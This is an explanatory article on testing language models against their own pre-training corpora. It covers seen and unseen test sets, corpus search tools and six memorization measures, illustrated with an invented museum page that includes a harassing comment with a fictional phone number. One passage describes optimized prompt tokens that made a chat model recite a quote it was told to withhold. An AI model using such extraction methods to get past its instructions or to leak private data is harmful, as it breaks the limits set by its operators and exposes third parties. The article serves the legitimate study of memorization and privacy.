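# Building test sets from a language model's own pre-training text: factual, instruction-format and safety-sensitive prompts

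## What does it mean to test a model on text it was trained on?

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, many of them web pages, and a few developers publish that collection with the finished model. Researchers can then take test prompts from the documents and compare the model's output with what the documents contain. They use these tests to find out whether the model repeats private or copyrighted text, whether it can use facts from its training text, and how much of its behaviour comes from particular documents.

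A model's pre-training corpus is the collection of text it is trained on during pre-training, the long first stage of training. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that came next in the text more likely. The procedure treats facts, instructions and insults the same way, as sequences to predict. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, gives a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens for five of them and a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens for four.

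Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into one people can talk to. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes the two usual steps as fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses, then reinforcement learning guided by ratings of the model's answers. Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during post-training.

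Memorization can be verbatim or factual. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) define verbatim memorization strictly, as the exact reproduction of a continuous run of training tokens. They check for it with a prefix test, giving the model the first part of a training passage and seeing whether it generates the rest. Other researchers also accept close matches, which is sensible when the only difference is a comma. Factual memorization means that the model correctly answers a question about a fact it saw only in documents, even if the answer doesn't resemble any sentence in them.

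A model can memorize a document's wording without learning its facts, and vice versa. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented documents, the conditions that produced verbatim memorization did not always help the models learn facts. Training on bare structured lists of facts improved question answering least, and training on varied documents about the same events improved it more. A failed prefix test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned what a page contains.

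### One web page, three prompts

Suppose that the corpus contains this short page, invented for the purpose:

> **The Harrow Lane Lamp Museum.** The museum opened in 1987 in a former herring cannery. Its curator, Tamsin Orrell, looks after 412 oil lamps. **How do I clean a brass lamp?** Wipe away the soot with a dry cloth, rub the brass with lemon juice and salt, and rinse it in warm water. **Comments.** Nobody at the museum picks up. Ring Orrell at home on 555-0142 and keep ringing until she answers.

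A prefix test on the first paragraph would give the model the text up to "in a former" and check whether it continues with "herring cannery. Its curator". The same page also provides a factual prompt, an instruction-format prompt and a safety-sensitive prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Evidence of memorization | Downstream behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | In what kind of building did the Harrow Lane Lamp Museum open? | "A herring cannery", in any wording, if the model could not have guessed it | A correct or incorrect answer |
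| Instruction-format | Explain in three steps how to clean a brass lamp. | The page's own sentence, word for word or nearly so | A response that does or does not follow the request |
| Safety-sensitive | Nobody at the museum picks up. Ring Orrell at home on | The number 555-0142 | A harmful continuation, a harmless one or a refusal |

For a factual question, the correct answer is both the behaviour being tested and the only evidence of memory, so the test works only if the model could not have found the answer some other way. "What does the Harrow Lane Lamp Museum exhibit?" would be a useless question because the museum's name contains the answer. Hartmann and colleagues give a subtler case. If one document identifies A as a student of B, and another identifies B as a professor at a certain university, a capable model can infer where A studies although no document states it. Kirchenbauer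 and colleagues guard against such leaks by asking GPT-4o, the model that had written their documents, every question both without and with the supporting document. Their multiple-choice tests use only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

The lamp-cleaning prompt has a different weakness, which is that its answer, lemon juice and salt, is common household advice. If a model recommends it in new words, that is no evidence that the model was trained on this page. A word-for-word match is much better evidence, although the sentence might have come from a copy elsewhere. Memorizing the page is also different from following the instruction. A model can produce three good steps without having memorized the page, while one that recites the page's single sentence has arguably failed the request for three steps. A model may be able to follow instructions even without post-training,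 since the pre-training data listed in *K2-Horizon* include 159 gigabytes of instruction-following text in the style of fine-tuning data.

Memorization and harm are easiest to confuse in the visitor's comment. If a base model completes it with 555-0142, it has both reproduced a training passage and disclosed a private number. If it gives some other number, the output shows no memorization of this page but still urges people to pester somebody, perhaps a stranger, by telephone. A post-trained model may well refuse when asked directly for Orrell's home number, but the refusal doesn't show whether the number is in the weights. Hartmann and colleagues point out that any test based on what researchers can extract will underestimate what a model has stored, since an untried prompt might extract more.

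### Why a seen set needs an unseen set

In ordinary benchmarking, evaluators treat a question that appears in the training data as spoiled, and they call the problem contamination. Here, researchers deliberately build the seen set from items they have verified to be in the training data. A high score on this set is ambiguous because some correct answers come from recall and others from ability, which includes inference, general knowledge and good guessing among the options. From the seen score alone, researchers can't tell how many answers came from each.

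Researchers can also score the model on an unseen set, made of comparable items that they believe are absent from the training data, so that recalling those items cannot help. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses seen and unseen multiple-choice questions to test OLMo 2, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The seen questions come from web and academic documents in the OLMo 2 corpus. The unseen questions are about events after 25 March 2025, which the paper sets as the cutoff for OLMo 2.

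The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 correctly answered 70% of the seen web questions, and 34% and 33% of the questions in two unseen sets. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 80% on the seen web questions and 44% on both unseen sets. Scores on all three sets rose by about ten points, so the simple difference between seen and unseen hardly changed. Without the unseen scores, a reader would probably conclude that the larger model had memorized more.

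Subtraction is only one way to combine the numbers. Suppose that ability alone answers a share *U* of the questions, and that recall then rescues a share *r* of those that remain. The seen score is

*S* = *U* + *r*(1 − *U*), which gives *r* = (*S* − *U*) / (1 − *U*).

Under this rule, *r* rises from about 0.55 in the smaller model to about 0.65 in the larger one, so the larger model does recall somewhat more. Neither rule is obviously the right one. Both need the score on the unseen set and assume the two sets would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither.

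That assumption is shaky here, because questions about recent news may be harder than questions about encyclopaedia entries. Ye and colleagues also filtered their main unseen set. They made each question open-ended, asked it eleven times of each of three OLMo 2 models, and kept only the questions that no model ever got right. The filter guards against knowledge that leaked in before the cutoff, but it also lowers the unseen scores. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The gap of 36 points or more is therefore better read as an upper-end estimate of what exposure contributed. The largest model still picked the right option 44% of the time on questions it had failed in every open-ended attempt, so many of the points in a multiple-choice test evidently come from the options.

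The same reasoning applies to the other prompts. If a model continues hostile comments from its corpus with abuse, a tester needs to know how it continues similar comments that were not in the corpus. Equal amounts of abuse would suggest that the model has a general tendency to produce it and that recall of particular comments plays little role. Hartmann and colleagues describe the cleanest control, which is a second model trained on the same data with one record removed. Few researchers can afford to train a second large model, so most compare two sets of prompts on one model.

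### Why the corpus has to be public

Testing a model on text it was trained on requires being able to look up what the training data contains. Heineman's (2026) Ai2 slides, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, distinguish closed models that users reach only through an interface, open-weight models that they can download, and fully open models that come with their data and training code. With a closed or merely open-weight model, a tester can guess that the training data included a famous book and did not include last week's news, but has no basis for guessing whether it included an obscure museum page.

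Publishing the corpus also helps researchers interpret a model's wrong answers. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on OLMo 2's internal activations and found that these could separate rare facts with 84% success, while the model's answers expressed them only 54% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to retrieve knowledge that the model holds. They can do so only because they had checked that the facts were in the corpus. Without that check, ignorance would explain the wrong answers just as well.

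Few developers publish enough for such a check. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. All 14 releases that they class as open-source or reproducible met their criterion for replicable data, and none of the 27 open-weight releases did. They note that this split partly reflects how they grouped the releases, since access to data was one of the criteria, but testers still have few models to choose from.

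Testers may not be able to search all of a model's training data even if the model is open source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, a model trained partly on a commercially licensed corpus. Soofi S meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which allows training data that developers document but cannot share. A tester who draws an "unseen" set for such a model cannot search the licensed data to check whether the set appears there.

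### The open models and their corpora

These are the main pairs of model and corpus in use in 2025 and 2026, together with the newest releases.

| Models | Pre-training text |
|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | The Pile |
| Comma (EleutherAI and partners, 2025) | The Common Pile, made up of openly licensed and public-domain text |
| OLMo 2 (Ai2, 7 to 32 billion parameters) | The OLMo 2 pre-training mix, followed by Dolmino-Mix-1124 |
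| OLMo 3 (Ai2, November 2025) | Dolma 3 Mix, followed by its Dolmino and Longmino mixes |
| K2-Horizon (September 2026, 0.9 to 375 billion parameters) | 21.6 terabytes of released data, including the web corpus TxT360-v2 |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative, October 2026) | Datasets on a public list, with versions and licences |
| Olmicro (Ai2, November 2026, 0.275 to 2.7 billion parameters) | Training data released with the models |

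The audit by Islam and Zaman adds some older or less common models, including BLOOM, Amber, MAP-Neo and the two Marin models. It also includes GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT, which, like Pythia, were trained on the Pile.

Pythia is the older standard, and researchers still train on its data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports new runs on the shuffled copy of the Pile that EleutherAI distributes for Pythia. But Pythia's models are dated. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest one scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time. These limits matter much more for factual questions than for a prefix test, where they matter little. Ai2 presents Olmicro as an update of Pythia's approach. Its 1,707 intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) let researchers test a model before and after it was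 trained on a given text. All five Olmicro models are base models, so researchers who want to study refusals must use another model family or do the post-training themselves.

OLMo 3 comes in both forms. VentureBeat describes its corpus, Dolma 3, as a six-trillion-token collection of web data, scientific literature and code. But the base model was trained on more than Dolma 3 Mix. An unofficial *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* describes two further stages before the base model is complete, a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question-answer text, and another on long documents. A tester who searches only Dolma 3 Mix could put a question in the unseen set that was in the midtraining data.

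The problem is worse with K2-Horizon, whose developers released the pre-training data but offer the later data only as pipelines for regenerating it. Regenerated text may not match the original word for word, so it is safer to test the public checkpoint from the end of pre-training. It also helps to confirm that the files are available. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the promised training data still missing the day after the models came out, though the later report links to it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) makes this check easier by listing every training dataset in a reproducible version.

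## How can one tell what a model has and has not seen?

When the training data is public, a tester can search it to find out whether a model has seen a text. The alternative is to guess from the model's behaviour. A membership inference attack scores a text by, for example, how probable the model finds it, and uses the score to predict whether the text was in the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested six such attacks on Pythia under carefully matched conditions, and none did significantly better than random guessing. Searching is much more dependable, but it requires some infrastructure because the corpora run to trillions of tokens.

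A search of the pre-training data must find no match for the texts in an unseen set, and those texts must also resemble the seen ones. Researchers have often failed to ensure this resemblance.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Most current search tools rely on a suffix array. A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses the string *aabaca* as an example. Its sorted suffixes are *a*, *aabaca*, *abaca*, *aca*, *baca* and *ca*, so its suffix array, counting positions from zero, is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Suffixes that begin with the same search string are next to each other in the array. To count *a*, a program uses binary search to find the first and last entries whose suffixes begin with *a*, and counts four entries in that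 range. Binary search halves the part of the array left to search at each step, so searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

Infini-gram, a search engine built by Liu and colleagues, does this with tokens in place of letters. It uses two bytes to store each token and five for the matching entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took two days to build on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a string then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and a 1,000-token string takes about as long as a two-token string. Since each entry points to a place in the corpus, the engine can also fetch the documents that contain the string. It also accepts combined queries, such as a search for documents that contain both "Orrell" and "herring".

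The index is several times larger than the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks it to 44% of the corpus's size with an FM-index, a compressed structure borrowed from genetics, and uses it to index 46 terabytes of web text. The smaller index is slower to use. Fetching a 3,000-character document can take 4.5 seconds, and searching for two strings in the same document becomes impractical.

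A tester with a fixed list of strings, say 50,000 candidate test passages, doesn't need an index. The Aho–Corasick algorithm searches for all of them in one pass through the corpus. It arranges the strings in a tree, where strings that begin alike share a branch, and adds "failure links" that the program follows when the next letter does not fit. *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) gives the example of searching the text *sherd* for the patterns *she*, *he* and *her*. After three letters the program has found *she*. The failure link leads to *he*, the longest ending of *she* that also begins a pattern, so the program reports *he* as well. The next letter, *r*, does not extend *she* but does extend *he*, which gives *her*. The program never rereads a letter, but each new list of strings requires another pass through the whole corpus.

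Hashing also takes one pass, and it can find partial overlap. The program cuts each test item into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of *n* tokens or words. It uses a hash function to turn each n-gram into a number of fixed size and stores the numbers in a table. It then hashes every n-gram in the corpus and looks up the result in the table. Two different n-grams occasionally produce the same number, so a tester should confirm each hit against the text. The tester also has to decide how much overlap counts. Testers commonly use runs of 13 and treat two documents as overlapping if they share 80% of these runs.

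### Tracing a passage back to its documents

These methods check whether a given string is in the corpus, but when a model has just written 400 words, nobody knows in advance which parts to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds those parts automatically. Suppose a model writes "The museum opened in 1987 in a former fish market", and the corpus contains the invented museum page, which has "herring cannery" instead of "fish market".

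For every position in the output, OLMoTrace first finds the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the corpus. Starting at "The", this run is "The museum opened in 1987 in a former". The run starting at "museum" ends in the same place, so the program drops it as part of the longer one. Each position needs only one lookup, in which the program searches the sorted list for the entire rest of the output. That text is usually absent from the corpus, but the search still finds where it would appear in the list. One of the two passages next to that point must be the corpus passage that shares the longest beginning with it.

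A real output produces dozens of trivial matches, such as "fish market", which must occur on thousands of pages. The second step therefore multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of output. These tend to be long spans with unusual words. When Liu and colleagues ranked spans by length alone, the documents they retrieved were less relevant. The program then fetches up to ten documents for each remaining span, merges the spans that overlap, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword relevance. Searching the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's pre-training, midtraining and post-training data takes about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens.

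OLMoTrace is good for browsing, but it does not give a full record of what the model has seen, because it discards most spans and shows at most ten documents for a passage that may occur ten thousand times. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

For test sets, a batch version is more useful. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the procedure as SimpleTrace to measure how much training text models reproduce with and without a prefix test. Unlike OLMoTrace, SimpleTrace lets a span run past the end of a sentence, so it keeps code and lists in one piece. It merges two overlapping spans only if the merged text occurs in the corpus, whereas OLMoTrace merges them regardless and can highlight a passage that no document contains. SimpleTrace also looks up the whole text to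 catch complete copies.

Barmina and colleagues tested it with 360 excerpts from three corpora. It found the exact text every time and the source document 357 times. The other three excerpts each occurred in more than ten documents. It took 7.4 seconds on 64 texts from Dolma 3, compared with 141 seconds for OLMoTrace. But they timed their own reimplementation of OLMoTrace, so Ai2's production system may well be faster.

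Building the index takes a lot of computing time and storage. For the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 CPU hours, which would take about three weeks on one machine with 128 processors, and the index fills 52 terabytes. Indexing Comma's training set of 464 billion tokens took about nine hours on the same number of processors, so Comma is a sensible first model for a small team. Testers can also query the indexes that infini-gram hosts for Dolma (the predecessor of Dolma 3), RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

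Short matches with the training data are weak evidence that a model has seen a prompt. Barmina and colleagues looked up sentences that do not occur in full in the training data. These sentences averaged 11 to 15 tokens, and the longest run that each shared with the corpus averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, about half the sentence. The longest shared run in any of them was 49 tokens. Xu and colleagues give an example of a false match, in which the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a web page where somebody asks it during an unrelated conversation. Even a genuine match on a question may not include the answer. Among the benchmark questions that Xu and colleagues found in a web crawl from early 2025, 30% appeared there without the correct answer. Before calling a fact "seen", a tester has to find both the question and the answer in the document.

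### Drawing the seen set

With a searchable corpus, a tester can draw a sample, but must first choose the unit. From the museum page one could draw the whole page, a passage of 100 tokens, a sentence or a fact, and each choice favours different texts. Giving every document an equal chance counts a two-line advertisement as much as a book, while giving every token position an equal chance lets the book dominate. For their prefix test, Barmina and colleagues drew 1,000 documents of at least 100 tokens from each corpus and used the first 50 tokens of each. This method is simple and reproducible, but it tests only the openings of documents, which often contain licence notices and menus.

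If a tester samples the corpus by position, a software licence that occurs 10,000 times is 10,000 times as likely to turn up as a passage that occurs once. A tester interested in distinct texts should keep one copy of each. Exact matching won't remove all the other copies. Barmina and colleagues note that the copies in Dolma 3 are often near-duplicate documents that sit side by side.

A plain random sample also reflects whatever the corpus has most of. When Comma continued the 1,000 documents drawn from its training set, 47% of its output looked like code, so nearly half the sample would have been of no use to a tester interested in prose. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which fixes in advance how many items to draw from each source, such as encyclopaedias, forums and scientific papers.

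A test set should group passages by how often they occur in the corpus, because repetition makes memorization more likely and most passages are rare. Meta did an early version of this for Llama 3, using a hash index of all the n-grams in its corpus to draw prompts of different frequencies (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Barmina and colleagues group passages that occur once, 2 to 9 times, 10 to 99 times, and 100 times or more, and these bands would suit most test sets.

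The number of times a string appears in the corpus depends on how long the string is. Comma's continuations included many long passages from its training data. The full passage appeared only once in the corpus in 44% of cases, but its first 50 tokens appeared only once in 19%. Corpus counts can also differ from the number of times the model was trained on the text. According to Wang and colleagues, the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters was trained on one and a quarter passes through its corpus, so it saw about a quarter of the data twice. A usable record therefore gives the exact string, its source document, the count, and how often the developers repeated that part of the data.

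### Where unseen text can come from

There are four practical sources of unseen text.

| Source | Why the model has not seen it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | The developers set it aside before training | Copies may remain in the training data |
| Text written after the data cutoff | It did not exist yet | Its topics and style differ from those of older text |
| Text later in the training order | The saved checkpoint had not reached it | The finished model has seen it |
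| Documented exclusion | The developers state that they left the source out | The source differs in kind, and copies may have arrived by other routes |

A random held-out split should be the best of these, because only chance determines which documents are held out, but web text is repetitive, and near-duplicates in the training set can make a held-out document familiar to the model. The Pile has random validation and test sets. Liu and colleagues removed every Pile training document with at least 80% of its 13-grams in those sets, which eliminated 1.3 million of 211 million documents, including 5% of those from GitHub.

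Deleting duplicates after splitting the corpus can make the training and validation sets differ in how often rare documents repeat. Wang and colleagues explain this with two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training set, deduplicating that set leaves one. If both land in the validation set, and the tester compares validation documents only with training documents, both remain. Deduplicating the whole corpus before splitting it avoids the problem, but only the developers can do that, and only before training.

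Barmina and colleagues count a sentence as unseen only if its source was written after the model's training data or the documentation states that the source was left out. The second criterion depends on good documentation. A recent crawl date is not enough, because new crawls often collect old pages. For Dolma 3, they used two web and PDF collections outside the OLMo 3 training data, along with new Wikipedia articles. They then searched the training-data index for every sentence and discarded any they found.

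That last check matters a lot with ordinary language. Barmina and colleagues also used everyday sentences that volunteers had written for Tatoeba, a public collection. Of 2,000 English sentences, 358 occurred word for word in Comma's training set and 826 in Dolma 3, so assuming that OLMo 3 had seen none of them would have been wrong for 41%.

Excluded sources also tend to be unlike the included ones. Barmina and colleagues used numerical representations of meaning to measure each sentence's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 10,000 training documents. At first, the sentences from excluded sources were no closer to the training data than the Tatoeba ones. Choosing the closest candidates raised the average similarity to 0.485 for both English corpora. Real training sentences scored 0.489 for Dolma 3 and 0.517 for Comma's corpus, so selection nearly closed the gap for Dolma 3 but left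 much of it for Comma's corpus.

### Why dated splits mislead

The most popular choice of unseen text is text written after the model's training cutoff, since this works even for closed models. WikiMIA, a test set for membership inference, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen. However, anyone who reads the articles can tell the two groups apart, since an article that mentions COVID-19, for example, cannot date from before 2017.

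Researchers check for this with a "blind" classifier, which learns to separate seen from unseen texts without querying the language model. If it succeeds, differences between the texts are enough to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues report that Debeshee Das and colleagues tested a bag-of-words classifier, which considers which words occur but not their order, on WikiMIA. It recognized 94.7% of the seen articles and mislabelled 5% of the unseen ones as seen. It did far better than all the published attacks on WikiMIA, which had access to the model.

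Random splits can fail the same check after careless deduplication. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random seen text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues reached an AUC of up to 0.86 with a bag-of-words classifier on some splits of the Pile whose makers had removed validation documents that overlapped with the training text.

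If a blind classifier can tell the seen and unseen sets apart, a gap in scores may not come entirely from exposure. The same doubt applies to the news questions Ye and colleagues put to OLMo 2. The classifier doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from other differences between the sets. Even sets it can't tell apart may not be equally hard, since two questions can use similar words and differ greatly in difficulty. It would help to run both sets on a model that has seen neither, if one exists.

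### Using the order of training

*CheckMIABench* avoids the date problem by using the order in which a model is trained on its data. Developers usually cut their documents into chunks of equal length and shuffle them before training. If they save a checkpoint partway through, the chunks used before that point are seen and the rest are unseen, and the split between them is random because of the shuffle. The test runs on the checkpoint because the finished model has been trained on both groups.

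Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile and to the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo. They had to stay within the first pass through the data, since a second pass repeats the same text. For each model family, they trained blind classifiers on 4,000 seen and 4,000 unseen chunks and tested them on another 1,000 of each. They ran the membership inference attacks on 1,000 chunks of each kind.

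| | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Step 97,000 | Step 400,000 |
| Unseen chunks from | Steps 97,000 to 98,500 | Steps 401,000 to 452,000 |
| AUC of blind classifiers | 0.490 to 0.505 | 0.491 to 0.496 |
| AUC of attacks on the model | 0.487 to 0.513 | 0.490 to 0.521 |

Each AUC has a standard error of about 0.013, so the blind classifiers did no better than chance, as expected from a clean split. The attacks did barely better than chance, so a good part of their earlier success probably came from differences between the texts. The models may still have memorized some text, because the result is an average over ordinary chunks. Wang and colleagues note that attacks may still work on some parts of the data, such as the Pile's code from GitHub. They also cite work by Jamie Hayes and colleagues in which stronger attacks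 succeeded but required training many additional models for comparison.

This method works only if the developers have released the data, the checkpoints and the exact order of training, as they have for Pythia and OLMo but not for Llama or Qwen. A checkpoint has not been trained on later chunks, but the same facts may have appeared in earlier ones. If the museum's page is in a later chunk but a travel blog in an earlier one gives the same opening date, the checkpoint may already be able to give the date. For factual questions, a tester would still have to search the earlier chunks for the answer. Unlike the other sources, training order lets testers compare checkpoints from before and after training on a given text. Researchers who train their own models can also choose at random which texts to insert.

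### What exact search misses

Every "unseen" label depends on a search that found no match, and exact search easily misses small variations in wording. In FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. A tester who counted only the first would put the phrase in the wrong frequency band. Differences in capitalization can cause the same error, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge about their own case-sensitive search.

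Those Olympic counts come from *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026), which presents a search tool that tolerates small changes in wording. The tool represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. It builds variants of the query one word at a time and drops any variant whose beginning doesn't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. On FineWeb-Edu, 95% of searches finish within 0.28 seconds. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes including the text, compared with 9.9 terabytes for infini-gram's index without the text.

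Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for 2,564 benchmark questions. Exact matching flagged 338 of them, and a soft search flagged another 36. They read the 36 by hand and judged 29 to be real overlaps. Eighteen of these had small differences, such as an added comma, and for the other eleven the corpus had the same problem with different numbers. A problem with different numbers counts as seen if the test is meant to show whether the model has met that type of problem, but not if it is meant to show whether the model has memorized the answer.

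The small number of extra hits does not show that paraphrases are rare. SoftMatcha 2 compares single words, so it misses even the match between "U.S." and "United States", and it is unlikely to find a sentence rewritten from scratch. SimpleTrace does not detect paraphrases either.

Copied code is also hard to trace when programmers rename variables, because each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did better than a competing method, HST, at finding the source of 7-token snippets with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind HST on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Longer snippets normally make a source easier to identify, but these also contained more changed names.

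String matching almost completely fails to detect translated text. A Danish version of the museum page would share little with the English one except "Tamsin Orrell", "1987" and "412". A tester can use infini-gram's combined queries to search for documents that contain the name and one of the numbers. This works for facts that include distinctive names, but it would not find a Danish recipe for cleaning brass, which has no such name.

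Facts that a text implies without stating are even harder to search for. The museum page gives 1987 as the opening year, so a model trained on it could infer that the museum was open in 1990, but a search for "open in 1990" would not find the page. A search can also miss stated facts when the text uses a pronoun or a description, as when a page names Orrell once and then writes "the curator" or "she". *LMEnt* (2025) addresses this by indexing a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens by the people, places and things it mentions. It identifies them from hyperlinks, from software that matches names to entries in a knowledge base, and from coreference resolution, which works out what words like "she" refer to. These methods found 115 million, 203 million and 310 million mentions respectively, or 400 million in total after accounting for overlap. At least 82 million of those came from coreference resolution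 alone. Such an index can show that a passage is about Orrell, but someone still has to read the passage to find out whether it says how many lamps she looks after.

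## How is memorization of a passage measured?

After confirming that a passage was in the training data, a tester checks whether the model memorized it. Researchers use at least six measures of memorization, which can give different results for the same output. The example here shows how, using two sentences from the invented museum page. It counts each word as one token and ignores punctuation.

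The tester gives the model the first eight words, "The museum opened in 1987 in a former". The page continues with eleven more:

> herring cannery. Its curator, Tamsin Orrell, looks after 412 oil lamps.

The model's continuation is slightly different:

> herring cannery. Its curator, Tamsin Orrell, cares for 412 oil lamps.

### Six measures

The standard measure is exact continuation, the strictest form of the prefix test. The tester splits a training passage into its first *k* tokens, *x*, and the tokens that follow, *y*. The passage counts as memorized if

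*M*(*x*) = *y*,

where *M*(*x*) is what the model writes under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Here *k* is 8 and the model fails, although it got nine of the eleven words right, including the curator's name. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, object that the test misses any passage that is only the model's second choice. They add that a developer can defeat it by instructing the model not to recite.

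Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance that the model writes *y* after *x* is the product of the chances of its tokens:

*P* = *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × *q*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …,

where *q* is the probability that the model assigns to a token, given everything before it. The tester doesn't have to generate any text to work this out, because feeding the true passage to the model gives the probability of each token in turn. Suppose that "looks" has a probability of 0.2 and each of the other ten words 0.9. Then *P* is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.07. The chance of getting at least one exact copy in *n* random samples is

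1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ,

which is 51% for ten samples and 95% for 42. Greedy decoding would never produce the sentence, however often the tester repeated it. But probabilistic extraction still gives no credit for "cares for". It also depends on the sampling rule. Many testers sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and under that rule one unusual word can bring the probability of a whole passage down to zero.

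A third measure is the longest matching span, the longest unbroken run of output tokens that also occurs in the corpus. In the example it is six words, from "herring" to "Orrell". Its advantage is that the match can come from any document. When Barmina and colleagues gave three models the first 50 tokens of training documents, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs exactly reproduced the document's next 50 tokens. Between 9.0% and 13.6% contained a run of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the corpus, so exact continuation missed most of the copying. The measure's weakness is that one changed word splits a run in two, and only the longer piece counts.

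Near-verbatim recall puts the pieces back together. A program finds the blocks of words that the output and a reference text share in the same order, joins blocks with only a small gap between them, and discards those that are still short. The score is

recall = *m* / |*B*|,

where *m* is the number of matching words that remain and |*B*| is the number of words in the reference. If the program tolerates a two-word gap, the museum sentence scores 9/11, or 0.82. Barmina and colleagues divide by the length of the output instead, since their outputs and documents differ greatly in length, and they average over every document that their search retrieves. Their scores are therefore much lower, and 0.03 is a high one. Near-verbatim recall treats all words alike. If the model had copied the sentence perfectly but written 300 lamps instead of 412, it would have scored 10/11 with the one important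 fact wrong. Paraphrases score close to nothing.

Schwarzschild and colleagues propose a measure based on compression. They search for *x*\*, the shortest prompt of any kind that makes the model write *y* under greedy decoding, and calculate the adversarial compression ratio:

ACR = |*y*| / |*x*\*|.

The passage counts as memorized if the ratio is above a threshold, which Schwarzschild and colleagues set at 1. The idea is that if five tokens of gibberish are enough to produce the eleven words about the museum, a ratio of 2.2, then most of the sentence must be stored in the model. Their program starts with five random tokens and adjusts them repeatedly. If they produce the passage, it tries again with one token fewer, and if they don't, it tries with five more. The program can miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the one it reports. The search still works on models instructed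 to withhold text. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotes, and it complied until they added a few optimized tokens, after which it recited one in full.

Counterfactual memorization comes closest to what people mean by saying that a model learned something from a page. Schwarzschild and colleagues credit the definition to Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues:

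mem(*y*) = average *S*(*y*) with *y* in training − average *S*(*y*) with *y* left out.

*S*(*y*) is any score for how well a model does on the passage, and each average is taken over many models trained on different samples of the data. If models trained with the museum page predict 85% of its words correctly and models trained without it predict 30%, the page's counterfactual memorization is 0.55. Subtracting the 30% removes what a model could have guessed without seeing the page, which none of the other measures do. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this approach too expensive for legal disputes. The score can also be low for text that occurs many times. If a travel blog had copied the museum page, models trained without the page could still recite it from the blog, and the score would fall towards zero.

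### Why a match is not proof of memory

A model can reproduce text that was not in its training data, most simply when the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using the 32-billion-parameter chat version of OLMo 2. They prompted it with the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 later entries that were not in it. The model repeated 70.1% of the openings from the training data exactly and 70.6% of the later ones.

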